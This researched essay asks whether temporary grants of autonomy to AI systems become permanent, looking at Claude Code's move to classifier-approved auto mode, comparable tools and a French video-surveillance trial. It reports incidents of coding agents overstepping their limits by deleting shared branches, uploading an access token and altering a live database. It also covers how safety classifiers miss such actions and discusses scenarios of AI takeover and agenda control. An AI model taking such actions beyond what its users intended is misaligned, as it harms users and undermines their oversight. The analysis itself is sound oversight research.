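# Do Temporary Grants of Autonomy to AI Systems Become Permanent?

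## What it would mean for delegation to ratchet

Automated systems now make many decisions that people used to make, from holding an aircraft at its altitude to removing posts from a website. Some of these arrangements begin as temporary ones, for a trial, an emergency or a single job. For example, a software team with a release due on Friday uses a coding agent, a program that writes and runs code. The agent normally asks for approval before each command, but on Monday the team lead turns off that requirement to save time. Three months after the release, the agent still runs commands without asking, because nobody changed the setting back, even though nobody had decided to make the change permanent.

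Delegation means letting a system make or carry out decisions that a person used to make. On Monday, the team lead made a grant of autonomy, which is a specific permission for a system to act without a person approving each action. A grant has a scope (here, the commands in one project) and sometimes an end date. This one had a reason but no end date, so whether it continued depended on the default, which is what happens if nobody makes a choice. On the Monday after the release, the default was that the agent kept acting without approval.

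If the grant had ended, the team would have gone back to approving commands one at a time. This is the fallback state, meaning the arrangement that applies when a grant ends or the system switches off. How well it works depends on the team's ability to judge the commands, and if nobody can still do that, the team has no working fallback.

Delegation ratchets when steps towards more of it are easier or more frequent than steps back, even after the reason for delegating has gone. Going back may still be possible, just as a ratchet spanner can be reversed by deliberately flicking a lever.

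### From emergency government to AI

The best-known account of such a process is *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), by the economic historian Robert Higgs. It found that much of the United States government's growth in the twentieth century came in bursts, during the world wars and the Depression, when the government took on new powers. After each crisis it gave up some of these powers but kept others, and so stayed larger than it would have been without the crisis. Higgs was concerned less with spending than with authority, which can remain available after years without use. For example, the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 gave the president wartime control over certain financial transactions, and Franklin Roosevelt relied on it in peacetime, in March 1933, to close every bank in the country.

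Two features of Higgs's account also apply to AI systems. First, he compares the path government took after a crisis with the path it would have taken anyway, so growth alone does not prove his claim. Second, not every crisis produces a ratchet. The depression of the 1890s brought no comparable expansion, which Higgs attributed to what Americans then thought government was for.

The AI version of the ratchet does not depend on a crisis. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes people gradually losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems outperform human experts in one area after another, until institutions no longer serve human interests and nobody can make them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) briefly describes the economic mechanism. A firm that keeps human managers in charge falls behind competitors that hand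 decisions to AI, so it does the same. Business then moves faster, and firms need still more AI to keep up. Eventually people lose the skills to take over again, and switching the systems off would be as disruptive as switching off the power grid. The paper describes the steps that lead there as "small, apparently sensible decisions", none of which looks like a surrender of control.

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), from the American policy research institute RAND, gives the most exact version of this idea. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach joint decisions. The paper assumes that a decision process can be described by its decisive coalitions, the groups whose members settle the outcome if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and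 Boudreaux propose tracking how the decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who is in them.

A five-member committee that votes by simple majority illustrates this, though the example is not RAND's. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. If AI systems hold two of the seats, only one of the ten is all human. With a third seat, they can outvote the humans. Moon and Boudreaux call this pathway AI enfranchisement. They also describe human disenfranchisement, in which people drop out of the deciding roles, and agenda control, in which an AI system shapes the options that reach the people who decide. Under agenda control, all five humans could keep their votes and still be unable to choose an option that never reached them. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control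 the most subtle of the mechanisms because people would not know what was missing.

Moon and Boudreaux show that the erosion has a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. This structural result doesn't establish how quickly or how probably that state would be reached. The condition is also not specific to machines. A junta of three generals would satisfy it, so one also has to look at who the members are. The case for irreversibility rests on more ordinary claims, of which Boudreaux gives three: AI systems in control would have to choose to hand power back, people might no longer have the expertise to use it, and removing the systems from every process they had entered would be costly and complex. The last two don't require an end state. They can hold for one team and one coding agent, where anyone can check them.

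Critics of the gradual accounts mostly object to what they omit. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues model only feedback that reinforces the trend. People who dislike where things are going organise, strike, legislate or refuse, and a scenario that omits these responses describes a society that never notices its own condition. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, includes some corrective feedback. In Hila's game-theoretic model, users who each delegate for good private reasons can together reach a state in which nobody checks enough, much as players in a prisoner's dilemma each make their best move and all end up worse off. But Hila treats such states as only locally stable, because a user who comes to believe that a system is unreliable changes strategy. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate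 Humanity?*, add that delegation is not yet disempowerment so long as people keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

The critics are right that an account of delegation should include reversal. But no scenario can establish how often people actually take back a grant of autonomy.

### Why a setting stays where it is

Most grants of autonomy are more modest than anything in the RAND model, and they probably persist because nobody changes them. Psychologists call this the default effect. People tend to end up with whatever applies if they do nothing, whether in a pension plan, on an organ donor register or on a settings page.

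The usual explanation has three parts. The first is effort. Leaving the agent alone takes none, while changing its mode means finding the setting and perhaps asking a colleague. The second is implied endorsement. People take the existing setting as advice from whoever chose it, so a new team member assumes somebody had a reason to switch the approvals off. The third is the reference point. Once the agent runs freely, the team judges every alternative against that, and bringing the approvals back feels like losing speed, even though they were normal a month earlier.

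*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants. Each dataset compared an opt-out default, where people must act to be left out, with an opt-in default, where they must act to be included. On average, the opt-out default raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). For yes-or-no choices, the increase was about 27 percentage points, which is large for a change that may consist of rewording one sentence on a form.

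The effects varied so widely that the average is a poor guide to any particular default. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were significantly negative. Chance in sampling would account for only about 2% of the variation between results. To explain the rest, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design involved endorsement, ease and the reference point. Effects were larger where endorsement or the reference point played a role, but ease made no measurable difference. Jachimowicz and colleagues warn against reading much into the finding on ease, since the ratings are rough and the difficulty of switching hardly varied between studies, whereas it varies a great deal between real institutions. Still, if the pattern holds, a one-click off switch will do little to keep a grant of autonomy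 from becoming permanent, because people would leave the grant in place when it looked approved and felt normal.

The sizes of these effects may be unreliable, because publication bias seems to have inflated estimates in the wider literature on nudges. (A nudge changes how options are presented but leaves all of them open; defaults are one kind.) Mertens and colleagues (2022) collected 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Later that year, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Journals prefer positive results, and small studies are published mainly when their effects happen to be large, so Maier and colleagues modelled both tendencies and averaged over the models that predicted the data best. This reduced the estimated average effect to 0.04 standard deviations.

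Their title somewhat overstates their results. For nudges as a whole, the corrected data fit "no effect" and "some effect" about equally well. For nudges that only supply information, the data strongly favour no average effect, by more than thirty to one. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, the estimate is 0.12 with an interval from 0.00 to 0.43, which leaves the question open. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the estimate for structural nudges rose to 0.23 and the data favoured an effect by about three to one. The methodology blog Data Colada makes a more basic objection, that averaging hundreds of such different interventions could not produce a meaningful number.

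Evidence from outside the journals suggests that nudges have real but small effects. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes how DellaVigna and Linos compared published trials with 126 trials that two government-linked "nudge units" ran on 23 million people. Nudges raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in the published trials and by 1.4 points in the units' complete records. The review *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports a larger synthesis of 1,638 primary studies, in which structural nudges had the biggest average effect (0.40), though not reliably bigger than the rest. The overall average effect was 0.27, but it fell to roughly zero under one correction for small studies, though that correction may go too far.

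Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for publication bias among default studies specifically. The results suggested that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing, but they caution that such tests are unreliable when results vary this much. Overall, the evidence suggests that defaults do influence people, but by less in the field than 0.68 suggests and by amounts that nobody can predict well. For a ratchet, how long the effect lasts may matter more than how big it is. A default doesn't need to be repeated, unlike the messages in home energy reports. *Emotion Beyond Bias* notes that the effect of those reports fades by 10 to 20 percent a year once the messages stop.

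### Two small models

Suppose a system can be in one of two states. At the lower level a person approves each action, and at the higher level the system acts alone. In any month at the lower level, somebody raises the autonomy with probability u. In any month at the higher level, somebody lowers it with probability d. If p is the chance that the system is at the higher level this month, the chance for next month is

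p(1 − d) + (1 − p)u

The first term covers systems that were up and stayed up, the second those that were down and went up. In the long run the chance stops changing. Setting the expression equal to p and solving gives

p = u/(u + d)

With a 10% monthly chance of moving up (u) and a 1% monthly chance of moving down (d), the system spends 91% of its time at the higher level, because a spell there lasts 100 months on average and a spell at the lower level lasts ten. This happens even though every change in the model is reversible and the model doesn't assume that anyone wants permanence. If d rises to 10%, the share drops to half.

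Only the ratio of u to d affects the long-run share, but their absolute sizes determine how soon anyone could notice the change. When u is 10% and d is 1%, the gap between the current share and the long-run share halves about every six months, so a team that starts at the lower level has a 68% chance of being at the higher one after a year. When u is 1% and d is 0.1%, the long-run share is still 91%, but the gap takes more than five years to halve. Researchers who studied this slower case for two years would find most systems still under approval and might conclude that there was no problem.

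The model's weakest assumption is that d is constant. It may rise after an accident, as Hila and Jedlička would expect. It may also fall the longer a grant lasts, if people lose the skill to do the task or build other work on top of the system, and this is the dangerous case. If the chance of reversal is 1% in the first month and shrinks by a tenth every month after that, the monthly chances add up to only 10% over all future months. The probability that nobody ever takes the grant back is then about 90%, even though reversal is possible in every month. This is a simple version of the gradual disempowerment argument, and it depends entirely on whether d shrinks.

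The obvious remedy is an expiry clause, a rule that ends a grant on a set date unless someone renews it. Let the term be T months, and let r be the probability of renewal each time the date comes round. The grant certainly lasts for its first term. After that, with probability r, it is back where it started, with the same expected life L ahead of it. So

L = T + rL, which gives L = T/(1 − r)

A twelve-month grant with an even chance of renewal lasts two years on average. If the chance of renewal, r, is 90%, it lasts ten years, and at 99% it lasts a century. Readers can therefore infer little from the word "temporary" in a measure's title unless they know r. The ten-year case is worse than having no clause at all in the example above, because an open-ended grant with a 1% monthly chance of reversal lasts 100 months on average, while the annual grant lasts 120 if nobody ends it early. Shorter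 terms help only if renewal does not become a formality. Cutting the term from twelve months to six halves the expected life if r stays at 90%, but if the more frequent reviews push r up to 95%, the expected life is 120 months again.

The dispute over defaults matters here too, because whoever writes the clause chooses whether the grant lapses or renews itself if nobody acts by the expiry date. An annual grant that people would renew 60% of the time if renewal took a positive decision would have an expected life of 30 months. If making renewal automatic added the 27 points that Jachimowicz and colleagues found on average, r would be 87% and the expected life would be 92 months. If it added only the nudge units' 1.4 points, the expected life would be 31 months, and the choice of default would hardly matter. Neither figure comes from renewals of autonomy, so the example shows only how much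 a grant's expected life depends on the size of the default effect.

### When persistence is deserved

Nothing so far distinguishes a ratchet from a good decision. Passengers have pressed their own lift buttons for decades, and few people think lift attendants should come back. If a system keeps improving, we would expect people to give it more autonomy and seldom take any away, which would also produce a high u and a low d. A grant made for a bad week may turn out to have been a good idea all along, so its persistence alone doesn't show that it is a ratchet. Higgs had the same problem with governments, which might have grown without any wars, so he compared them with the path they would otherwise have taken.

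For a grant of autonomy that path is seldom visible, but three questions get at it indirectly.

A grant of autonomy may be ratcheting if it outlives its reason. The coding agent's grant did, since it was made for a release that has already gone out. This test works only if somebody wrote down a reason that can stop being true, such as "until Friday's release" rather than "to save time." Outliving the original reason is only a warning, because the grant may have gained a better one. The team may have found, for example, that it had never refused a command.

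*Would the institution grant the same autonomy today?* The test is to suppose that approvals were still required and ask whether the team, knowing what it knows now, would remove them. Sometimes newer teams provide direct evidence. If new teams in the same company, with the same agent and the same kind of work, mostly choose to keep approvals while older teams mostly run without them, inertia is a better explanation than merit for the older teams' practice.

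The difficulty of going back complicates this question. A team that can no longer read the agent's commands may be right to leave it alone, even though the grant itself caused the team to lose that skill. It therefore helps to ask the question twice, once with people's skills as they are and once as if they had kept the skills they lost. If the answers differ, the grant remains because people have become dependent on the system, whose quality alone would not be enough to sustain it.

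The most telling of the three questions is whether bad evidence lowers a system's autonomy. Someone who raises autonomy because the system's record is good should lower it, at least in scope or for a while, when the record turns bad. If good months lead to wider permissions but serious errors lead only to a memo, the record is not what governs the grant. Leaving a permission in place after an error can still be reasonable, for example when the developer finds and fixes the fault within a day. A run of errors with no reduction in autonomy is therefore much stronger evidence of a ratchet than a single case.

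Deciding whether to keep a grant also requires evidence, and some of it disappears when review ends. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI system's recommendations, but a falling rate could mean either that the system has improved or that people have stopped checking. Once the system no longer needs approval, the rate is necessarily zero, and nobody sees the commands that a reviewer would have refused. A year with no known problems is therefore much weaker evidence for keeping a grant if nobody was reviewing the commands.

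## Coding agents: from approving each command to automatic approval

In 2026, the default settings of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, changed in a way similar to the invented example of the team that forgot to turn its approvals back on. In March, Anthropic introduced automatic approval for people who were already skipping the approval prompts. By the end of September, interactive sessions on every plan started with it unless someone had chosen otherwise. Automatic approval had no end date, so it never came up for renewal, and Anthropic's argument for it changed as more people got it.

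Anthropic reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, so this default applies to a large part of many programmers' work.

### What an approval prompt asks

A person describes a task to a coding agent, whose language model reads the project's files, takes an action such as editing a file or running a command, and uses the result to choose the next action. The commands often run with the person's own access, so a mistake can cause damage well beyond the project. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published on 25 March 2026, lists examples from the company's internal incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a live database. Anthropic attributed these incidents to overeagerness, meaning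 that the model pursued the user's goal but went further than the user intended.

An approval prompt pauses a coding agent before an action and shows the user the proposed command. The user can approve it, refuse it, or approve it and tell the agent not to ask again. Users can also write allow-rules, which approve a whole class of commands in advance. An allow-rule grants autonomy within a set scope but with no end date, and the scope is easy to misjudge. A rule for the project's test command permits little else, but a rule for any command that starts with "python" permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger.

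Anthropic's documentation describes a range of permission modes. In manual mode, the agent reads files freely but asks before most edits, shell commands and network requests. A looser mode lets it edit files in the working directory without asking, and "bypass permissions" mode removes nearly all checks. Auto mode lies between manual and bypass. A second AI model, the classifier, reviews the riskier actions instead of the person and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond the request. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because a plausible explanation could make a bad command look acceptable.

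A sandbox separately limits which files and network addresses a command can reach, whoever approved it.

### From research preview to starting point

Manual approval was the default when auto mode appeared, and Anthropic's post *Auto mode for Claude Code* called that default "purposefully conservative". The post presented auto mode as a safer alternative to a startup option named "dangerously skip permissions", which some developers used to leave the agent alone with a long task. Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview for its Team plan and recommended using it in isolated environments. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reported that an administrator had to approve auto mode first, and each developer then had to enable and select it.

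Over the next four months Anthropic widened access and removed some of these steps. It brought auto mode to the individual Pro plan in the week of 18 May. In early June it added the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where users still had to opt in by setting a variable (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had dropped that requirement by 11 July, according to Classmethod's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* (2026). Also in July, it renamed the manual setting from "default" to "Manual" (release notes, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*).

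Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Hall confirmed in *PSA* (2026) on 14 August that the change had taken effect. Enterprise customers and users of the cloud platforms kept manual approval so that administrators could review the change, but Anthropic said it planned to switch them too within about a month.

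The rollout took slightly longer. Anthropic's release notes (2026) show that auto mode became the default on the cloud platforms on 25 September and on every remaining plan on 28 September, for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. Enterprise administrators can still set a different mode for their organisation or disable auto mode altogether. Sessions still start in manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and promised to email Enterprise administrators before switching their organisations.

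Ganglani (2026), in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, complained that the September change had loosened teams' oversight without anyone signing off on it. He is right about the sign-off. In March an organisation got automatic approval only if an administrator agreed to it, whereas by October it got it if the administrator did nothing. His word "quiet" is a little unfair, though, because Anthropic had announced the change seven weeks earlier and users see a notice about it when their first session starts in auto mode.

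### What users did when the default still asked them

Many people had moved towards automatic approval on their own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code sessions from before auto mode existed. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Inertia can't explain this rise, because manual approval was the default and users had to switch away from it.

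Whether the rise is a ratchet depends on how often people go back to approving commands, which the study doesn't report. Suppose every experienced user sometimes turns approvals off and sometimes turns them back on. In the two-state model, a steady share of 40% would then mean that users are one and a half times as likely to turn approvals back on after a fully autonomous session as they are to turn them off after a supervised one, which is the opposite of a ratchet. But the share would also be 40% if two in five experienced users had turned approvals off for good and the rest had never turned them off. The rise may also reflect selection, since people who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start.

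Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newcomers with around ten sessions (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work). Anthropic takes this as a sign that people move from approving each step beforehand to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but some of the rise is bound to happen because a person who approves every command can object at the prompt and has little need to interrupt. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These interruptions are mostly ways of steering the work. An interruption also has to arrive before the command finishes, and deleting a directory can take less than a second.

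The August announcement added figures from the months when auto mode was optional. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic had reported in March, but only 61% of the agent's plans for whole tasks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed. By June, 49.5% of active terminal users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. It doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote rules, so the share of users with a very broad rule could be nearly half or about a quarter.

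Anthropic concludes from the 97% approval rate that many people were clicking without reading. The figure is weak evidence for that, because most commands are harmless and an attentive reviewer would approve most of them too. The automated reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, approves around 99% of the requests it receives, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, and OpenAI does not treat this as a sign of carelessness. The contrast with plans doesn't settle the question either. People reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, which is as much a matter of taste as of safety, and a rejection only leads to another draft. Someone had to show people a bad command to find out whether they read the prompts.

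### 1,053 testers and one bad command

Anthropic did this through a research vendor, which recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

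The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused six that it had allowed. Testers caught about 17% of the bad commands that appeared early in a session, and about 5% of those that appeared after they had answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

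Review by these testers would have added little to the classifier. They caught only six of the 116 commands it let through, about 5%, so having them check everything it passed would have raised the combined catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The classifier blocked the other 137 of the 143 commands that the testers refused.

The decline from 17% to 5% fits what Anthropic calls approval fatigue, where people stop paying attention after too many prompts. But fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, since testers near the start of a session already missed five bad commands in six. Some may have brought a habit of clicking "yes" from work. Others may not have cared what happened to an environment that the vendor had built for a study and would presumably discard. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the bad command appeared at a random point in the session. If it didn't, testers with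 long sessions may have been less careful to begin with.

The testers didn't have their own code, customers or jobs at stake, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work, but knowing that they were being evaluated probably made them more careful. The experiment can't show which effect was larger. The result is good evidence that frequent prompts about routine commands are a poor safeguard when the person reading them has little to lose. It is weaker evidence about prompts shown to an engineer who is changing a payment system and knows what each command should look like.

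The commands may have favoured the classifier. They were clearly dangerous, and because the vendor swapped them in, they presumably had little to do with the task. The classifier compares an action with what the user asked for, so a command unrelated to the request is the easiest kind to catch. The incidents in Anthropic's own log are harder to catch because the agent was doing roughly what the user wanted.

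The classifier did worse on those harder cases. Anthropic's March tests included 52 real overeager actions, collected from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The classifier missed 17% of them, about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly took something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes) does not obviously authorise overwriting the history of a shared branch. Users know what they meant by a request, so those who read the approval prompt are better placed than the classifier to catch this kind of error.

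Part of the 17% miss rate came from a design choice. The classifier first runs a quick filter that leans towards blocking, then a slower check of whatever the filter flagged. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the slower check reduced wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted missing more overeager actions in return for far fewer interruptions, which makes sense for a product meant to interrupt less.

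### The careful reviewer and the average one

Anthropic said in March that the 17% meant auto mode was "a substantial improvement" for people who had been skipping all the checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who had approved every action carefully. It also said auto mode was not "a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

In August the question was whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". Anthropic still warned about high-stakes work and recommended that people review changes to production infrastructure themselves, but it did not repeat its advice to use auto mode in isolated environments. A warning is also less effective once the default has changed. A careful reviewer who ignored every announcement kept the prompts in March but lost them from August. Vonk (2026) wrote in *Auto mode becomes the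 default in Claude Code* that a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it. He saw this as different from choosing auto mode, which he had done himself two months earlier.

This history can be read as a better safeguard replacing one that had already failed, and the experiment strongly supports that reading. If its rates held in real work, dangerous commands would get past the average person almost eight times as often as past the classifier (86.4% against 11.0%). Auto mode also lets agents do more, which creates more chances for something to go wrong. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. That doesn't mean it runs nine times as many commands, though. Anthropic found about 25% more pull requests among Team and Enterprise users who had adopted auto mode, so the extra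 work would probably not cancel out a nearly eightfold drop in missed dangerous commands.

As the new default, auto mode reduced the autonomy of some users' agents. While it is on, it suspends allow-rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as a blanket rule for Python, so commands that used to run without any check now go to the classifier.

The other reading is that people's poor reviewing lowered the standard that automation had to meet. The manual mode asked for approval of nearly everything, users stopped reading the requests, and Anthropic then compared its classifier with those users. The less carefully people read the prompts, the stronger the case for removing them. Delegation can ratchet this way without bad faith or any improvement in the system. The classifier did improve, though. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic cases, and the miss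 rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. But the August announcement gives no new figure for the 52 real overeager actions, where Anthropic had conceded that a careful person might do better.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is also less convincing than it looks. Anthropic took sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade how harmful the agent's actions were and whether the user had asked for them. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harm that nobody had explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic had advised them to keep manual review for high-stakes infrastructure. If they followed the advice, the agent was most able to damage a production database in the manual sessions,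 and the gap would appear even if both kinds of review worked equally well.

Another test measured resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, made 720 attempts on each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. With permissions bypassed, the average success rate on Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%. Almost all of the resistance came from the models, so the test provides little evidence about the classifier, and it did not include human reviewers.

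The two readings differ on people like the careful reviewer, whom an average can hide. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in twenty catches every dangerous command and the others catch 9%, which gives an average of about 13.6%, as in the experiment. Switching everyone to the classifier would raise the average to 89% but lower the careful users' catch rate from 100% to 89%. Each tester saw only one bad command, so the experiment can't distinguish this population from one in which everybody is equally inattentive.

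For ordinary work by ordinary users, the evidence suggests that Anthropic replaced a safeguard that barely worked. The August comparison doesn't show the same for high-stakes work, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it does. But the same default applies to both kinds of work, so someone who starts a toy project in auto mode will probably still be using it when the project has customers.

The default also had less effect on the people Anthropic first built the feature for. Someone who starts Claude Code with the option that skips permissions still gets no checks, because that option overrides the default. Someone who set another mode in a settings file keeps it, though they may see a one-time prompt to change to auto mode. The switch automatically moved only people who had never set a mode.

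### What Codex and Cursor do by default

Anthropic could have tried to repair human review by asking fewer and better questions, which is closer to what OpenAI's Codex does. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default runs on a person's computer in a sandbox that has no network access and typically confines it to the current project. It runs routine commands inside the sandbox without asking. When it needs to go outside the sandbox, it asks for approval, and OpenAI's documentation lists the user as the default reviewer.

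Codex users can opt to send these requests to an automated reviewer called Auto-review. OpenAI gives a good reason for making the reviewer a separate agent. Training pushes the main agent to complete the task, so it can treat an approval boundary as an obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to judge the request. Unlike the public default, the configuration OpenAI describes for its internal use turns Auto-review on, but it also requires the sandbox and restricts network access.

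Codex never asked about each command the way Claude Code did, so it did not keep the safeguard that Claude Code gave up. A Codex user may see far less of what the agent does inside the project than a Claude Code user in manual mode, but by default a person still decides when an action could affect something outside the project. Anthropic's March write-up described sandboxes as high maintenance because each new capability needs configuring and work that needs the network breaks the isolation. Claude Code also offers a sandbox, which users can combine with auto mode.

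Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, took an approach between OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, argue, much as Anthropic does, that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. Cursor's classifier became the default for new users, while existing users had to turn it on in their settings. This preserves existing users' unexamined habits as well as their deliberate choices. It doesn't slow the change in the long run, since new users eventually outnumber old ones.

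Cursor's classifier can open the project's files before it judges a command, so it can look inside a script that the agent is about to run. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of conversations are interrupted at least once. The system interrupts people less than some earlier arrangements did; one group of business customers had seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. Gomes and McPeak don't report what share of dangerous actions the classifier lets through.

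The three companies agree that an automated reviewer should handle at least some approvals. Their defaults differ, so none of those defaults was technically required.

### Ways back to manual approval

Returning to manual approval is easy in Claude Code. Shift+Tab switches a session from auto mode to manual, and a line in a settings file makes manual the default again. Users can also add rules that forbid particular commands or always require a prompt for them. Switching to auto mode is even easier, because a manual-mode prompt for a shell command can include the answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode". A tired reviewer therefore sees the offer just when another command needs approval.

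Anthropic's auto mode also pauses if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and the agent then asks for approval again. The pause is brief, because approving the action that triggered it turns auto mode back on. Harmful commands that the classifier lets through don't count towards either limit, although they would be a better reason to reduce the agent's autonomy.

The rule for unattended runs has become weaker. In March, Anthropic wrote that repeated blocks would end the process. According to the current documentation, the agent instead skips the blocked action and keeps working.

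Anthropic did reverse at least one extension of the default. On 29 September it made auto mode the default for some unattended sessions, in particular those on the cloud platforms and those that send no usage data. On 16 October it returned them to manual mode, where calls that need approval fail unless someone has arranged approval in advance. The release notes give no reason, so Anthropic may have been responding to unfavourable evidence or merely fixing a change that broke people's scripts. The reversal shows that a company can withdraw a default within 17 days, before many users have come to rely on it.

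Smaller changes since then have both reduced and increased the agent's autonomy. From 6 November, when Anthropic's servers can't check an action in certain sessions, the agent asks or refuses instead of falling back on a local classifier as it did before. From 9 November, mods (add-ons that alter how Claude Code works) can use tools without a permission prompt, even if the user has written a rule that requires one, though rules that forbid an action still apply. Both changes alter how much autonomy "auto mode" grants without changing the default mode, and few users will have read the release notes.

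Some engineers do take decisions back. The best descriptions come from Vorwerck's interviews at three companies, where three engineers kept human approval for actions in which a mistake would affect other people. At the software company Gusto, Chad Kunsman leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and checks each call to a live system by hand. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, Kai Zhou uses auto mode for all his coding but returns to manual approval when the agent reviews a colleague's work on his behalf. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

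When auto mode arrived, Zhou shelved a prototype he had built that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person through the messaging service Slack. This was a loss, because the prototype kept a human decision for the actions most likely to matter and presumably would have produced few enough prompts for people to read them.

In Vorwerck's account, all three decided in advance which tasks deserved a human check, rather than adopting these habits after a failure. Anthropic published these interviews to promote auto mode, so they are unlikely to include a team that had an accident and brought back sign-off for everyone. The incidents Anthropic describes from its own use of auto mode are also ones the classifier prevented, including a command that would have shut down hundreds of processors during training runs. They therefore can't show whether an organisation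 would reduce the agent's autonomy after the safeguard failed.

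## Algorithmic video surveillance in France: a temporary law extended twice

In May 2023, ahead of the 2024 Paris Olympics, the French Parliament authorised a trial of software that analyses security-camera footage at large public events. Unlike Anthropic with auto mode, Parliament set an end date, and the authorisation expired on 31 March 2025. Parliament revived the trial in 2026 in a law on the 2030 Winter Olympics. Within months it extended the trial again, to more places and for longer periods.

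### Delegating attention

The software analyses live video and alerts an operator to eight kinds of event: abandoned objects, weapons, people or vehicles going the wrong way, intrusions into closed areas, people on the ground after a fall, sudden crowd movements, overcrowding and fires. An alert gives the camera, the time and the type of event but doesn't show which part of the picture triggered it, so the operator has to find the cause. Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 prohibits facial recognition and other biometric identification. It also prohibits any prosecution or other decision about a person based on an alert alone.

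France therefore let the software direct operators' attention but left the final decision to people. The national railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them, according to *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the report by the trial's evaluation committee (Comité d'évaluation). The software helps choose which screens they look at. This is a mild form of what Moon and Boudreaux call agenda control, since operators can act only on what they see. It is mild because nobody was watching most of the cameras before and operators can still open any camera.

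France's National Consultative Commission on Human Rights warned in June 2024 that operators might simply follow the alerts, but in the trial they mostly didn't. During the Olympics, the Paris transport company RATP counted 1,569 technically correct alerts, and its staff passed 14 of them to the security control room. A correct alert could still be useless, for example when it showed a maintenance worker in a tunnel.

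### Thirty-three events

Between April and December 2024, the Paris police, SNCF, RATP and the city of Cannes tried the software at 33 events, on about 800 cameras in all. The trials cost about €0.9 million. Cannes used a product from Videtics, and the others used one from Wintics.

The table gives the share of alerts that were correct. It combines the committee's counts with a count for overcrowding at SNCF from *Rapport d'information*, by the senators Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025).

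| Event | User and period | Alerts | Correct |
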